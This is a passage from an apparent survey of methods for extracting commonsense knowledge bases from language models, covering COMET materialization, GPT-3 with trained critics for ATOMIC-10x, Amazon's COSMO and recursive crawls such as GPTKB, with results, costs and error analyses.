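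Raters judged 72.6 percent of the sample from the BART and ConceptNet knowledge base typical and 17.0 percent untypical, which leaves about a tenth without a verdict. For ConceptNet itself, that share is under 3 percent. The models' lower typicality is therefore partly due to statements that raters couldn't judge or agree on. Excluding these would raise BART's typicality to 81 percent and ConceptNet's from 93.6 to 96 percent.

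BART's 72.6 percent is also lower than the 84.5 percent that Hwang and colleagues reported for BART in 2020, but the comparison is loose because the seeds and the rating scheme were different. Some of the drop was to be expected, because Hwang and colleagues rated one answer per question and took their questions from assertions that people had written. Materialization takes ten answers to every question, including questions that nobody would ask.

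In return, materialization yields far more assertions. If the sample percentages hold for the whole base built from GPT2-XL and ConceptNet, it contains about 644,000 typical assertions, compared with 154,000 in ConceptNet itself, and about 207,000 untypical ones, compared with 6,000. The base has no label to separate typical assertions from untypical ones, only a score that doesn't measure truth.

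### Why the models added to ConceptNet and not to Ascent++

Both models trained on ConceptNet produce more of the human statements than ConceptNet contains. At the loosest level of matching, GPT2-XL's recall is nearly four times ConceptNet's, or roughly 2,000 of the CSLB sentences compared with 500. Both models trained on Ascent++ produce fewer of the statements than Ascent++ contains.

Nguyen and Razniewski presume that this is because of where the seeds came from. ConceptNet is fairly small and has obvious gaps. It lists only one location for a rabbit, "a meadow", and both models added sensible ones such as a cage, a zoo and a pet store. Language models are trained on far more text than ConceptNet's volunteers wrote, so they can add to it. Ascent++, however, was extracted from web text, and the models' pretraining text was not fundamentally different.

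This explains why the models could add little to Ascent++, but not why they scored so far below it. The seeds scored 8.9 percent, GPT2-XL 6.0 and BART 2.6. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason, because the same GPT2-XL reached 9.0 percent on the same subjects after training on ConceptNet. The Ascent++ seeds seem to have led it to generate other statements about those subjects, perhaps because many of these seeds are odd fragments of web text. Separate experiments are needed to determine how far the seeds shape what a model appears to know.

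Some of the gain over ConceptNet comes from size, since the GPT2-XL base has almost six times as many assertions and so more chances to match. But size alone isn't enough for high recall, because the base from BART and Ascent++ is even larger and has a recall of only 2.6 percent.

Recall also rewards a model for listing every option. A knowledge base that lists a bike as having two, three, four and twelve wheels gets credit for the right number and no penalty for the others. With both seed sets, GPT2-XL had higher recall than BART but lower typicality, so neither measure is much use alone.

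All of these recall figures are low, and even the best base has no match for 91 percent of what people said about the 638 concepts. Some of those statements are probably in the base but worded too differently to count as a match, and others don't fit any of the thirteen relations. GPT2-XL may therefore encode more than 9 percent of what people know about these concepts.

### Four kinds of error

Nguyen and Razniewski describe four common kinds of error. They give examples but no overall counts, so it isn't clear which kind does the most damage.

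The first type of error is what they call co-occurrence misreading. The model gives a word or phrase that often appears near the subject but doesn't stand in the relation asked about. Examples are (locomotive, AtLocation, bus stop), (running, CapableOf, put on shoes) and (supermarket, CapableOf, buy milk). In the last example, the model has learned that supermarkets and buying milk are connected but got the roles wrong, since the customer buys the milk. Some of these errors may come from the design of the study. One of their examples is (war, Desires, kill people), and it is hard to think of a good answer to what a war desires.

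In the second kind of error, the model copies the subject into the object. BART, trained on ConceptNet, generated 130 objects for "chicken", and 45 of them contained that word. According to the resulting knowledge base, a chicken can kill, eat and cook chicken, and people use a chicken to feed chicken. These errors also confuse roles, since people do all of these things to or for chickens.

The third kind of error involves numbers. When asked what a bike has, GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet ranked "four wheels" first, "two wheels" third, "three wheels" fourth and "twelve wheels" fifth. The model had learned that vehicles have some number of wheels, and "four wheels" is presumably a common phrase because of cars. This is the clearest case of the score reflecting how likely a wording is rather than whether it is true. We can see the contradiction because beam search returns several answers. Greedy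 decoding would probably have added only one of them to the knowledge base, so we couldn't have seen that the model also produces the right number.

The fourth is redundancy. BART's two best answers for what a doctor can do were "visit patient" and "visit patients". GPT2-XL trained on Ascent++ gave both "prescribe medication" and "prescribe drug". Removing duplicates doesn't help, because it removes only identical text. Redundant answers are true, so they don't lower typicality, but they make the knowledge base look bigger than it is and take up places in the list of ten that other knowledge could have filled. Nguyen and Razniewski suggest clustering similar assertions, and later projects have developed this further.

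These errors give someone inspecting the model a more specific description of what it learned than a typicality of 66.6 percent does. For example, the model connects supermarkets with buying milk but can't identify who does the buying.

### Counting, joining, ranking and searching

Once the assertions are in a database, anyone can ask questions about all of them at once. Nguyen and Razniewski demonstrate four types of query.

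Counting is the simplest. They took the base from GPT2-XL and ConceptNet and counted how often each object appears under each relation. These are the three most common objects for eight of the relations:

| Relation | Most common objects, with number of assertions |
| --- | --- |
| AtLocation | desk (3,210), cabinet (2,481), sock drawer (1,771) |
| CapableOf | branch out (963), branch off (747), taste good (556) |
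| Causes | death (2,504), tears (1,290), happiness (1,254) |
| HasA | more than one meaning (1,387), seeds (1,316), peel (1,170) |
| HasPrerequisite | metal (1,965), plastic (1,594), water (1,423) |
| HasProperty | good (2,615), useful (2,585), good for (1,746) |
| HasSubevent | breathe (1,006), swallow (721), take off shoes (658) |
| PartOf | new testament (914), human experience (683), alabama (667) |

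Since the base contains no duplicates, each count is also the number of subjects that received that answer. COMET gives "sock drawer" as a location for 16 percent of the subjects and "death" as an effect of 23 percent. "Sock drawer" is therefore a stock answer, which the model gives for small objects and evidently for many other things.

The other rows contain similar stock answers. The most common things that subjects can do, "branch out" and "branch off", rarely occur in the ConceptNet seeds, so their frequency doesn't come from there. "More than one meaning" is a property of words, not of the things they stand for, and "good for" is an incomplete phrase.

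A count can't show where a stock answer comes from. It may come from GPT2-XL's pretraining, from fine-tuning, or from the rule that every question must have ten answers. Once the model runs out of good answers for where a locomotive or a war is found, it still has to fill the remaining places. The count also gives a tenth-place answer the same weight as a first-place one. To check whether the model tends to put things in sock drawers, one could count only first answers and see if the drawer is still near the top.

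Joining combines assertions that share an element. To find the subevents of subevents, for example, a query finds pairs such as (X, HasSubevent, Y) and (Y, HasSubevent, Z), and counts how often each Z appears. The most frequent were breathing, swallowing, holding one's breath, thinking and smiling. This is reasonable, since nearly everything people do involves breathing. No single question to the model would produce this list, because each output covers only one step.

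Joins can also spread errors. Nguyen and Razniewski queried the most common parts of locations by finding where things are and then what those places have. The results were beaches, seeds, "lot of trees", peel and "more than one meaning". Three of these are also the table's three most common HasA objects. They appear in the join because the model attaches them to so many subjects, presumably including many places.

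Another join searched for animals that eat their own kind and returned chickens, flies, grasshoppers, mice, penguins and worms. Some of these animals do, but a model that copies "chicken" into a third of its answers about chickens would produce the same result by copying alone. The query is therefore more useful for finding cases of copying than for learning about animals. Joins also depend on exact wording and can continue only from an object that is also one of the 10,926 subjects.

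Ranking sorts assertions by score, either within a subject or across the whole base. The assertion that a librarian is in a library ranks far above the one that an elephant is in a tree, a difference that asking about each separately would not show without the scores. Rankings within one subject and relation are more reliable than global ones because of how the software library handled length. High-scoring errors, such as a bike having four wheels, may also teach an inspector more than the bottom of the list, where the model gave its answers little probability.

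Once COMET's answers are stored, a text search can find every assertion that contains a given word, in any position. A search for "airplane" returned (airplane, AtLocation, airport), which a user could also get by asking COMET about airplanes. It also returned assertions with "airplane" in the object: (flight attendant, CapableOf, travel on airplane), (traveling, HasSubevent, sleeping on airplane) and (scrap paper, UsedFor, making paper airplane). COMET works only from subject to object, so without the stored answers a user would have to think of asking about scrap paper to get the last one.

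## Prompting a general model and filtering what it says

COMET learns from hundreds of thousands of assertions that people wrote, and its users have to supply every subject. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) avoided both requirements by prompting GPT-3 with a few examples, having it write the subjects as well as the answers, and then using a critic to remove bad assertions. Distillation usually trains a small model to match the output probabilities of a large one. This version is called symbolic because the small model learns from human-readable text that the large one wrote. The text is a knowledge base called ATOMIC-10x, with 6.46 million assertions, about ten times as many as people had written for the same relations in ATOMIC 2020.

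### How GPT-3 wrote ATOMIC-10x

The GPT-3 models of 2020 were good at continuing a pattern, so each prompt is an unfinished list.

For the first round, which generated events, West and colleagues chose 100 example events from ATOMIC 2020, avoiding errors and near-repeats. Each prompt listed ten of them, drawn at random and numbered, and ended with the number 11 and a blank for GPT-3 to fill. The ten examples kept changing, so no single set could shape all the output. GPT-3 picked each token at random from the most probable ones, up to a combined probability of 0.9, with a penalty for words it had already used. This produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in ATOMIC 2020 by the same count.

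The second round generated the objects of the assertions, which the paper calls inferences. It covered seven relations: how the event makes PersonX look (xAttr) or feel (xReact), what happens to PersonX as a result (xEffect), what PersonX intended (xIntent), wants next (xWant) or needed beforehand (xNeed), and what could prevent the event (HinderedBy). Each relation had its own template with ten examples.

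The xNeed template starts with a line introducing a list of what people need for certain situations. Ten numbered sentences follow, each with an event in a "before" clause and a precondition in the main clause. "Before Maria bakes a cake, Maria has to buy flour" would fit. The eleventh sentence has a new event in its "before" clause and breaks off after "has", leaving GPT-3 to supply the precondition. The prompt omits the label xNeed because only a precondition can sensibly complete the sentence. In the xEffect template, the words "as a result" lead GPT-3 to give a consequence of the same event instead. The prompts use ordinary names because GPT-3 did better with them than with "PersonX", and West and colleagues changed the names back to "PersonX" afterwards.

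GPT-3 gave ten answers for every combination of event and relation:

165,000 events × 7 relations × 10 answers = 11.55 million assertions

Removing duplicates and fragments of one or two characters cut the output by about 44 percent, to 6.46 million inferences. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, wrote the events in ATOMIC-10x, but running it nearly 12 million more times would have cost too much, so the smaller Curie wrote the inferences about them.

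West and colleagues put the total cost at about $6,000, or $0.001 per assertion. Their estimate for crowdsourcing is $0.06 per assertion.

A larger set of assertions can be less varied. ATOMIC-10x has over a million assertions about how PersonX feels, but they contain only about 2,000 different objects, while the 62,000 human-written ones contain about 12,000. This is partly the stock-answer problem again, but feelings are also easy to repeat because GPT-3 usually described them in one or two words. By contrast, the 1.03 million assertions about obstacles contain 874,000 different objects.

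Three crowd workers rated each of 3,000 assertions sampled from ATOMIC-10x, and a majority accepted 78.5 percent. They accepted 86.8 percent of a sample from the human-written ATOMIC 2020. ATOMIC-10x thus has about five million acceptable assertions, compared with half a million in ATOMIC 2020, but it also has about 1.2 million that raters would reject.

### Training the critic

To remove the bad assertions, West and colleagues needed a classifier that could predict the raters' verdicts. They took 10,000 random assertions from ATOMIC-10x and had each one rated by a single worker. They counted an assertion as accepted if the worker rated it often or sometimes true, and as not accepted if the worker rated it farfetched, invalid or "too unfamiliar to judge".

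West and colleagues used 8,000 of these labels to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that is much smaller than GPT-3 and suited to classifying text. They used the other 2,000 for tuning and testing. The critic worked best when they first trained it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Workers earned 17 cents per task, and each task covered several assertions, so all 10,000 labels must have cost less than $1,700 in wages.

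The paper describes the combination of GPT-3 and the critic with a formula:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x | p) · A(x)

Here x is an assertion and p is the prompt. P_L is the probability that GPT-3 produces x from that prompt, and A(x) is the critic's output, 1 for acceptable and 0 for not. The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is needed because the products no longer add up to 1 once some of them are zero.

Suppose GPT-3 has three possible answers for the effect of the event "X cannot find his shirt": "X buys a new one" with probability 0.5, "X is wearing a shirt" with 0.3, and "X looks in the laundry" with 0.2. The critic scores the second answer 0 and the others 1. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.5, 0 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum, 0.7, gives 0.71, 0 and 0.29. This removes the contradictory answer and keeps the other two in the same proportion. If the critic rejects every answer,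 the knowledge base contains no entry for that event and relation.

In practice, researchers can get the same effect without calculating these probabilities by sampling from GPT-3 and deleting what the critic rejects. The critic outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose a cutoff below which A(x) counts as 0.

West and colleagues also tried filtering by GPT-3's own probability for each assertion instead of using a critic. This worked much worse, as one would expect from the COMET scores.

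### Filtering 1,000 assertions

A stricter cutoff gives a smaller knowledge base with a higher acceptance rate. West and colleagues tested four cutoffs and had people rate a sample of the assertions that remained at each one. The first two columns of the table show their figures. The other columns apply those figures to 1,000 assertions from the unfiltered base, and are approximate because the paper rounds the sizes.

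| Size of base (millions) | Accepted by raters (%) | Kept out of 1,000 | Acceptable, kept | Unacceptable, kept | Acceptable, discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 (no critic) | 78.5 | 1,000 | 785 | 187 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 88.4 | 790 | 698 | 75 | 87 |
| 4.4 | 91.5 | 682 | 624 | 46 | 161 |
| 3.0 | 95.3 | 465 | 443 | 18 | 342 |
| 2.5 | 96.4 | 387 | 373 | 10 | 412 |

Raters accept 785 of the 1,000 unfiltered assertions, reject 187 and can't judge 28. The mildest cutoff removes 210 assertions, more than half of them bad. This raises the acceptance rate by ten points, above that of the human-written knowledge base.

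Each further tightening of the cutoff removes fewer bad assertions and more good ones. Going from 682 assertions to 387 removes only 36 that raters would reject but about 250 that they would accept. At the strictest cutoff, two thirds of the assertions the critic has discarded are acceptable.

This is still worthwhile for someone building a knowledge base, because generating more assertions costs only a tenth of a cent each, and even the smallest version is four times the size of the human-written base. Filtering also made the base less repetitive. The share of assertions that differ clearly in wording from the others for the same event and relation rose from 68 to 80 percent. West and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may reuse common sentence patterns when it writes something inconsistent, which would make such assertions easy for the critic to recognize.

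### What filtering does to faithfulness

A strict cutoff removes nearly all of the 187 bad assertions, so the filtered knowledge base can mislead someone who uses it to study the model. Suppose GPT-3 often generates assertions that people who lose their jobs feel relieved. If the critic rejects these assertions, a reader of the filtered base would conclude that GPT-3 associates losing a job only with sadness and worry.

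Not every assertion the critic rejects is a false belief. West and colleagues describe two kinds of rejected assertion. Some combine an event and an inference that don't fit together, such as a shirt being missing and X wearing it. Others are odd in themselves, such as any assertion about the event "PersonX has a fire in the bath".

To find out how much each kind matters, they trained critics that saw only part of the assertion and measured how well each ranked good assertions above bad ones. A random ranking scored 79.3, and the full critic scored 94.0. A critic that saw only the event scored 86.2, and one that judged the event and the inference separately scored 87.1. About half of the critic's benefit therefore comes from rejecting odd events and phrases without checking whether the event and the inference go together, and these rejections reveal little about GPT-3's commonsense knowledge.

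The critic can also remove true assertions that the raters didn't recognize. An assertion that a worker found too unfamiliar to judge was labeled "not accepted" in the training data, the same as a false one, so the critic can learn to reject whatever lies outside its raters' experience. Each training label also came from only one rater, and West and colleagues' raters showed only moderate agreement, scoring 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement beyond chance.

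A second experiment in the paper indicates how strongly a critic affects the result. West and colleagues repeated the procedure on a smaller scale with two freely available models, GPT-J and T5-11B, and with the human-written assertions. They trained a separate critic for each source.

| Source | Accepted before filtering (%) | Accepted among the critic's top 30 percent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATOMIC 2020 (human-written) | 84.0 | 90.0 |
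| GPT-3 Curie | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-J | 71.7 | 87.8 |
| T5-11B | 64.7 | 92.2 |

Before filtering, the sources' acceptance rates differ by up to 19 points. Afterwards they are within about four points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance with only about 90 assertions behind each figure. Someone building a knowledge base can therefore match an expensive model by pairing a cheap one with a strict critic. But the acceptance rate of a filtered base is almost no guide to the quality of the model that produced it, because the rate also depends on the filtering.

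An inspector should therefore keep the rejected assertions and their critic scores. This requires only extra storage, and a builder can still apply any cutoff to the same file later. The inspector can then count and search the rejected assertions like the rest, for example to find which feelings appear in them most often.

Keeping the duplicates, or at least a count of them, is also useful. ATOMIC-10x contains an answer once whether GPT-3 gave it in one or seven of its ten attempts at a question. Since the attempts are random samples, a false answer that appears once may be an accident of sampling, but one that recurs, or appears for many similar events, is much better evidence of something the model has learned.

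### I2D2: a small model trained on its own best output

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) aimed to get good general statements in plain sentences, such as "birds can fly", from the much smaller GPT2-XL. On its own, GPT2-XL is bad at this. When prompted about board games, for example, it wrote that they can be placed in one of three categories and began to list them.

Their first remedy was a modified beam search that penalized any continuation with more than one function word (such as "in" or "of"), a connective such as "although", or a repetition of the subject. The first two rules keep statements short, and the third would have prevented the COMET error in which a chicken eats chicken. They also started many prompts with "generally", "typically" or "usually", which made GPT2-XL less likely to generate a story.

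I2D2 gave GPT2-XL 1.6 million prompts about 39,000 everyday things and goals, and generated ten statements per prompt. It trained a critic on about 12,000 rated statements. In a step called self-imitation, it fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the statements the critic accepted and generated everything again. Raters accepted 45 percent of the original model's unfiltered statements, 58 percent after one round of self-imitation and 62 percent after two.

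After filtering, over 90 percent of the resulting knowledge base, Gen-A-tomic, was acceptable. The best GPT-3 version in the comparison reached 82 percent, and Bhagavatula and colleagues conclude that a small model can outperform a much larger one. But only the small model had a critic to filter its output. Without the critic, 62 percent of its output was acceptable, well below GPT-3's figure, so the critic accounts for the lead. GPT-3 also supplied many of the 39,000 subjects used as input.

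Self-imitation causes another problem for inspection. With ATOMIC-10x, the critic affects only what stays in the knowledge base, and the raw output still comes from an unchanged model. In I2D2, the critic's choices become training data, so after the first round even the raw output reflects the judges. These judges were crowd workers from North America, and Bhagavatula and colleagues warn that the knowledge base mostly represents what counts as true there.

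### NovaCOMET: open questions instead of relations

The 2023 project *NovaCOMET* replaced fixed relations with ordinary questions. West and colleagues first used 21 different prompts to get about 102,000 everyday situations from an OpenAI model. A second model then wrote ten questions and answers about each situation or, in half of the cases, only statements without a question. The result has 2.2 million entries and 823,000 different questions, whereas ATOMIC-10x has seven relations.

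Unlike a fixed list of relations, open questions let an inspector see which questions the model generates. However, the most frequent ones, such as what time it is, who PersonX is and what the weather is like, are disappointing because they would suit almost any situation.

West and colleagues trained the critic on 20,000 ratings, again with one worker for each. When they had three workers rate the same 200 entries, agreement was only 0.32, lower than for ATOMIC-10x. They then compared two ways of using the critic's scores. The first deleted every entry that the critic gave less than a 99 percent chance of being plausible, and still kept more than half of the entries. The second kept every entry and included its score in the training data, so that users could ask the trained model for answers with a high score.

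The critic made much less difference to NovaCOMET than it had to models trained on ATOMIC-10x two years earlier. A small model trained on all of ATOMIC-10x gave acceptable answers 78.4 percent of the time, and training on the most strictly filtered version raised this to 87.5 percent, which was higher than GPT-3's own score. NovaCOMET scored 84.7 percent without the critic, 84.8 percent with filtering and 86.1 percent with the critic's scores included in the training data. With 100 test questions per version, these three results are too close to tell apart. The critic likely mattered less partly because the newer OpenAI models made fewer mistakes.

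Keeping the scores seems the better choice for inspection, since it preserves the whole base and costs nothing in quality.

### COSMO: a deployed base at Amazon

The best-documented commercial use of the method is at Amazon, where Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *COSMO*, a commonsense knowledge base about why people buy things. Its forerunner, *FolkScope* (2022), covered two product categories and used pairs of products that customers had bought together. The model was given a sentence explaining that a customer bought both items because they share a certain property, and it filled in the property. *COSMO* covers 18 categories and adds a second kind of data, searches followed by purchases. For instance, if a customer searches for shoes for pregnant women and buys a slip-resistant pair, the model can generate the statement that pregnant women need slip-resistant shoes.

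Yu and colleagues sampled about five million such purchases and prompted OPT, a family of open models from Meta, because they couldn't send private customer data to ChatGPT or GPT-4. They then used simple rules to remove incomplete sentences, paraphrases of the search or product, and reasons that would fit anything.

Professional annotators judged 30,000 of the remaining explanations by answering five questions about each, including whether it was plausible and whether it was typical of why people buy the product. The results were poor:

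| Kind of behaviour | Plausible (%) | Typical (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search followed by a purchase | 44.3 | 35.0 |
| Two products bought together | 14.5 | 9.0 |

For products bought together, the model's explanations mostly covered only one of the two and left out what they had in common. Some explanations were empty, for example that customers bought two things because they liked them. The sampling favoured less popular products, so these percentages don't describe all of the output. They do show that the method can fail badly when the question is hard.

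A critic trained on these judgements kept explanations with a plausibility score above 0.5, and the finished base has 29 million assertions. About five in six are about products bought together, and the annotators had accepted few explanations of that kind. Yu and colleagues don't give an acceptance rate for the base after filtering, so it is hard to know how well the critic worked.

They also found the pipeline too slow and expensive to run for every new search, so they fine-tuned LLaMA, a smaller Meta model, on the 30,000 annotated examples to write and judge explanations. Amazon used part of this work to suggest ways of narrowing a search. In tests over several months with about a tenth of its US traffic, sales rose by 0.7 percent and use of the suggestions by 8 percent. These figures show that the system is useful, but they don't measure whether its assertions are true. The knowledge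 base also doesn't represent the knowledge in OPT well, because customer records determined its subjects and annotators influenced which assertions were kept.

### Critics and prompted bases since 2025

Researchers now often use a large language model as the critic. They can then specify what counts as acceptable without collecting thousands of labels. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), which pairs events from ATOMIC with typical follow-ups, a prompted model answers 27 true-or-false questions about each pair, and a single wrong answer means the pair is rejected. On a small sample, the model rejected 26 percent of pairs, while a human annotator using the same questions rejected 16 percent. The critic is deliberately strict, because losing good pairs was considered better than keeping bad ones.

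The choice of critic can greatly change how many assertions a filter deletes as false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), which concerns named entities rather than common sense, used three models with web search to judge assertions. Each model labeled between 76 and 84 percent of them true. But Llama-4-Scout, which used fixed search queries, labeled 19.9 percent false, while Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labeled fewer than 2 percent false and classed most of those they didn't label true as plausible.

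Like trained critics, prompted critics raise precision but discard some correct statements. In *ThinkEval* (2025), also not about common sense, GPT-4o accepted 71 correct assertions and 10 wrong ones, and rejected 12 correct ones. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) found that every filter it tried raised precision, but an especially strict one lost the most correct answers.

A third option is to use a ready-made critic. One such critic, VERA, was trained on about seven million commonsense statements, according to *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, and can score any statement without new labels. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) describes how earlier work used VERA to keep statements scoring above 0.5, and proposes a newer critic for the same purpose. A ready-made critic's scores reflect the views of whoever labelled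 its training data for a different project.

Some recent knowledge bases have no critic. Tonga and colleagues removed only duplicates and malformed entries, about 4 percent of the total, from their English assertions about daily life in five countries. Native speakers still judged most of a sample correct. The main weakness was relevance, since only 40 percent of the English assertions for England and Indonesia were specific to the country. A critic trained to detect false statements would not have helped, because most of these assertions were true.

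How much filtering a knowledge base needs still depends on the model. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) had two models write commonsense statements for two sets of reasoning problems, then subtracted the percentage of wrong statements from the percentage of correct ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 28 and 14. Llama-3.1-70B scored −12 and −25, so it wrote more wrong statements than correct ones. Quality can also vary by relation. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) used a language model to add two relations to ATOMIC. In a sample, about 97 percent of the statements about what prevents an event were accurate, but only 76 percent of those about what enables one.

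In *PCoKG*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) prompted a model to react to ATOMIC events as people with different Myers-Briggs personality types would, and filtered its answers through a debate. They collected 521,316 results. For each answer, one model role argues that it suits the personality type, a second argues that it doesn't, and a third acts as judge. If the answer fails, the original model tries again using the judge's comments. This probably improves the answers, but it makes the knowledge base harder to interpret than one built with a simple filter, since an answer may now contain the judge's suggestions. The debate also tests only whether an answer fits the type, so the knowledge base may be most informative about the model's stereotypes of Myers-Briggs types, which psychologists have criticized as a way of describing personality.

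### When to prompt and when to fine-tune

Prompting is the better starting point for most new projects. It needs at most ten examples per relation instead of thousands, and adding a relation requires writing a new template. It also works with models whose weights are not public.

The main argument for fine-tuning is that a smaller fine-tuned model costs less to run many times. Amazon fine-tuned one because it had to answer a constant stream of new searches, and owning the model also kept customer data within the company. Fine-tuning also makes the output more uniform, so it needs less cleaning.

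Claims that small fine-tuned models write better assertions than large prompted ones need some care. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with about a billion parameters or fewer on their own knowledge base. These models scored 14 to 15 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, while large prompted models such as o4-mini scored 5 or less. But the reference answers come from the same knowledge base as the training examples, so the fine-tuned models learn its phrasing. A large model that gives an equally good answer in different words scores lower.

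Prompting is also better for inspection because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on a large seed set alters the model that the inspector wanted to study. The examples in the prompt still influence the answers, but an inspector can see how much by replacing them and rerunning the same questions within hours. Fine-tuning remains useful for models that have only been pretrained and don't keep to a format when prompted, though a few dozen seeds are then preferable to a million.

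## Letting the model's own answers supply the next questions

A knowledge base built from a fixed list of subjects covers only those subjects. Nguyen and Razniewski took their 10,926 subjects from ConceptNet, so their bases have no entry for anything that ConceptNet's volunteers overlooked, even if the model could have supplied facts about it. ATOMIC-10x comes closer to taking its subjects from the model, because GPT-3 generated the events, but the answers about those events never became new questions. For example, if GPT-3 generated the answer that someone who loses their keys calls a locksmith, nobody then prompted it for what happens when someone calls a locksmith.

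Recursive extraction removes the list by taking new subjects from the model's answers:

1. Put one or more seeds in a queue.
2. Take the first subject from the queue and ask the model for assertions about it.
3. Store the assertions.
4. Pick out the objects that could themselves serve as subjects.
5. Drop any that have already been in the queue, and add the rest to the end of it.
6. Return to step 2, until the queue is empty or the run reaches a limit on subjects, depth, time or cost.

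Researchers call this crawling, after the way search engines follow links from page to page. New subjects go to the end of the queue, so the model answers questions about every subject one step from the seed before any subject two steps away. A subject's depth is the number of steps between it and the seed.

The queue can grow very fast. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), which builds expert systems by recursing over concepts, gives the worst case. If every answer yields *h* new concepts, a crawl to depth *d* needs 1 + h + h² + … + hᵈ prompts. With 30 new concepts per answer, that is 31 prompts at depth 1, 931 at depth 2 and 27,931 at depth 3. The paper's crawls normally stop at depth 1, and it describes depth 3 or more as impractical in general.

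That formula assumes that no two answers mention the same thing. In a real crawl, step 5 drops more and more objects as the stock of known subjects grows. Each question removes one subject from the queue and adds the new ones its answer mentions, so the queue shrinks, and the crawl can end, only once answers add fewer than one new subject on average.

### Doing without lists of subjects and relations

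A model can also propose subjects without any recursion. Hao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *BertNet*, searched for subject and object together. The user describes a relation with a sentence such as "The potential risk of A is B" and a few example pairs, such as eating candy and tooth decay. Software paraphrases the sentence into at least ten versions, and the language model then scores each candidate pair on each version:

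f(h, t, p) = α log P(h, t | p) + (1 − α) min{log P(h | p), log P(t | p, h)}

Here *h* is the subject, *t* the object and *p* one version of the sentence, and α is 2/3. The first term measures how probable the pair is as a whole. The second measures the probability of its less probable half, so a pair can't score well if one half fits badly. The final score is a weighted average over all the versions, so a pair has to fit the relation and not just one phrasing of it. Versions that suit the example pairs count for more.

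Scoring every possible pair would take too long. RoBERTa, one of the models, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which makes 2.5 billion pairs from single tokens alone. Hao and colleagues therefore used only the second term of the score to find candidates, then calculated the full score for those. The second term lets the search discard a bad half of a pair early.

For 20 ConceptNet relations, raters accepted 88 percent of the pairs in a set of 6,700 extracted from RoBERTa, 81.6 percent in a set of 24,300 and 55 percent in a set of 230,000. The search keeps the highest-scoring pairs, so going from the second set to the third added about 206,000 pairs, of which only about half were right. The method also works for relations that no database has, such as "A is capable of, but not good at, B", which holds for a chicken and flying. But a person still has to think of the relation, and BertNet does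 not query the model further about the things it finds.

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, used neither list. They started with only a seed subject, such as Alan Turing, and asked a 2022 version of GPT-3 which relations apply to it, such as place of birth and education. They then asked for the objects of each relation and treated those objects as new subjects.

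To keep out errors, they taught GPT-3 to answer "Don't know" by putting some questions it had got wrong in the prompt, with "Don't know" as the correct answer. This made GPT-3 more accurate, but it also produced fewer facts, so they had it rephrase the subject and the relation and asked again with each wording. They kept only objects that at least two wordings of the relation produced.

Across 100 test seeds, the plain version without these measures was right 54.6 percent of the time one step from the seed and 43.4 percent over two steps. The full version scored 83.3 and 82.0 percent, and about 91 percent on another 20 very famous seeds. The drop in the plain version shows a risk specific to recursion, which is that a wrong object becomes a subject and the model then makes further statements about it. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two steps because of this risk and the number of prompts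 needed. A subject with ten relations would need one prompt to list them, thirty to rephrase them and up to forty to find the objects, before any rewording of the subject.

Nearly all the seeds were named entities, but a few were ordinary kinds of things, including donkey, whale, maple and rose. Cohen and colleagues give no separate results for these.

### One prompt per subject: GPTKB

Hu and colleagues made crawling cheap enough for a very large run. They replaced the separate steps for relations and objects with a single prompt asking GPT-4o-mini for all the facts it could give about a subject. They then used a second prompt to have the model identify the named entities in a batch of the resulting objects, and added those entities to the queue.

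The crawl started from a single subject, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who anticipated hypertext. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it at depth 10, after prompting GPT-4o-mini with 5.8 million subjects. About half of the answers were empty. The prompt asks for an empty answer if the model doesn't know the subject or the subject isn't a named entity. The other 2.9 million subjects yielded 101 million assertions.

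The crawl took 27 hours, covering about 60 subjects a second. Hu and colleagues could work this fast because OpenAI let them submit up to a million subjects at a time. They paid $3,500 including trial runs, or about 0.06 cents per subject. Similar crawls of larger models have cost more. According to Giordano and colleagues, the GPT-4.1 crawl that produced GPTKB v1.5 cost over $14,000, and the GPT-5.1 crawl for *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* cost $7,000.

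The wording of the prompt influenced how many assertions the models returned for each subject. Without guidance, they returned about the same number for every subject, so Hu and colleagues added the hint about 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and gave "5 or 10" as an example for less popular ones. In the finished base, 860,000 subjects have 10 assertions, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. The number of assertions about a subject is therefore poor evidence of how much information the model contains about it.

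### Why GPTKB follows only names

In their first attempts, Hu and colleagues did not filter what joined the queue, and the crawls drifted into translations and other facts about language. Objects include people, dates and long descriptive phrases, and asking the model about a phrase leads to more phrases. They solved this by restricting the queue to named entities.

It also excluded most common sense. GPTKB's entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham lists "Cartoonist" as an occupation and "Humor" as a genre, but the crawl follows up on neither. It never prompts the model for what cartoonists do or why people laugh, and if it did, the prompt would instruct the model to return an empty list. About 64 million of the 101 million assertions end in an object that the crawl doesn't follow up on, though many of these are dates and numbers. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a model write encyclopedia articles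 and follows the links in them, similarly removes generic terms before it continues.

A commonsense version of the crawl would have to replace the filter with some other way to decide what to ask about next, or with a fixed point at which to stop. A name either refers to a particular individual or it doesn't, and the number of individuals that people have written about is large but limited. Everyday subjects have no such limit, because one can always make a longer one that is still sensible. A crawl could go from "umbrella" to "rain", then to "wet street", "slipping on a wet street" and "slipping on a wet street in the dark".

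### Alternating between concepts and cultures

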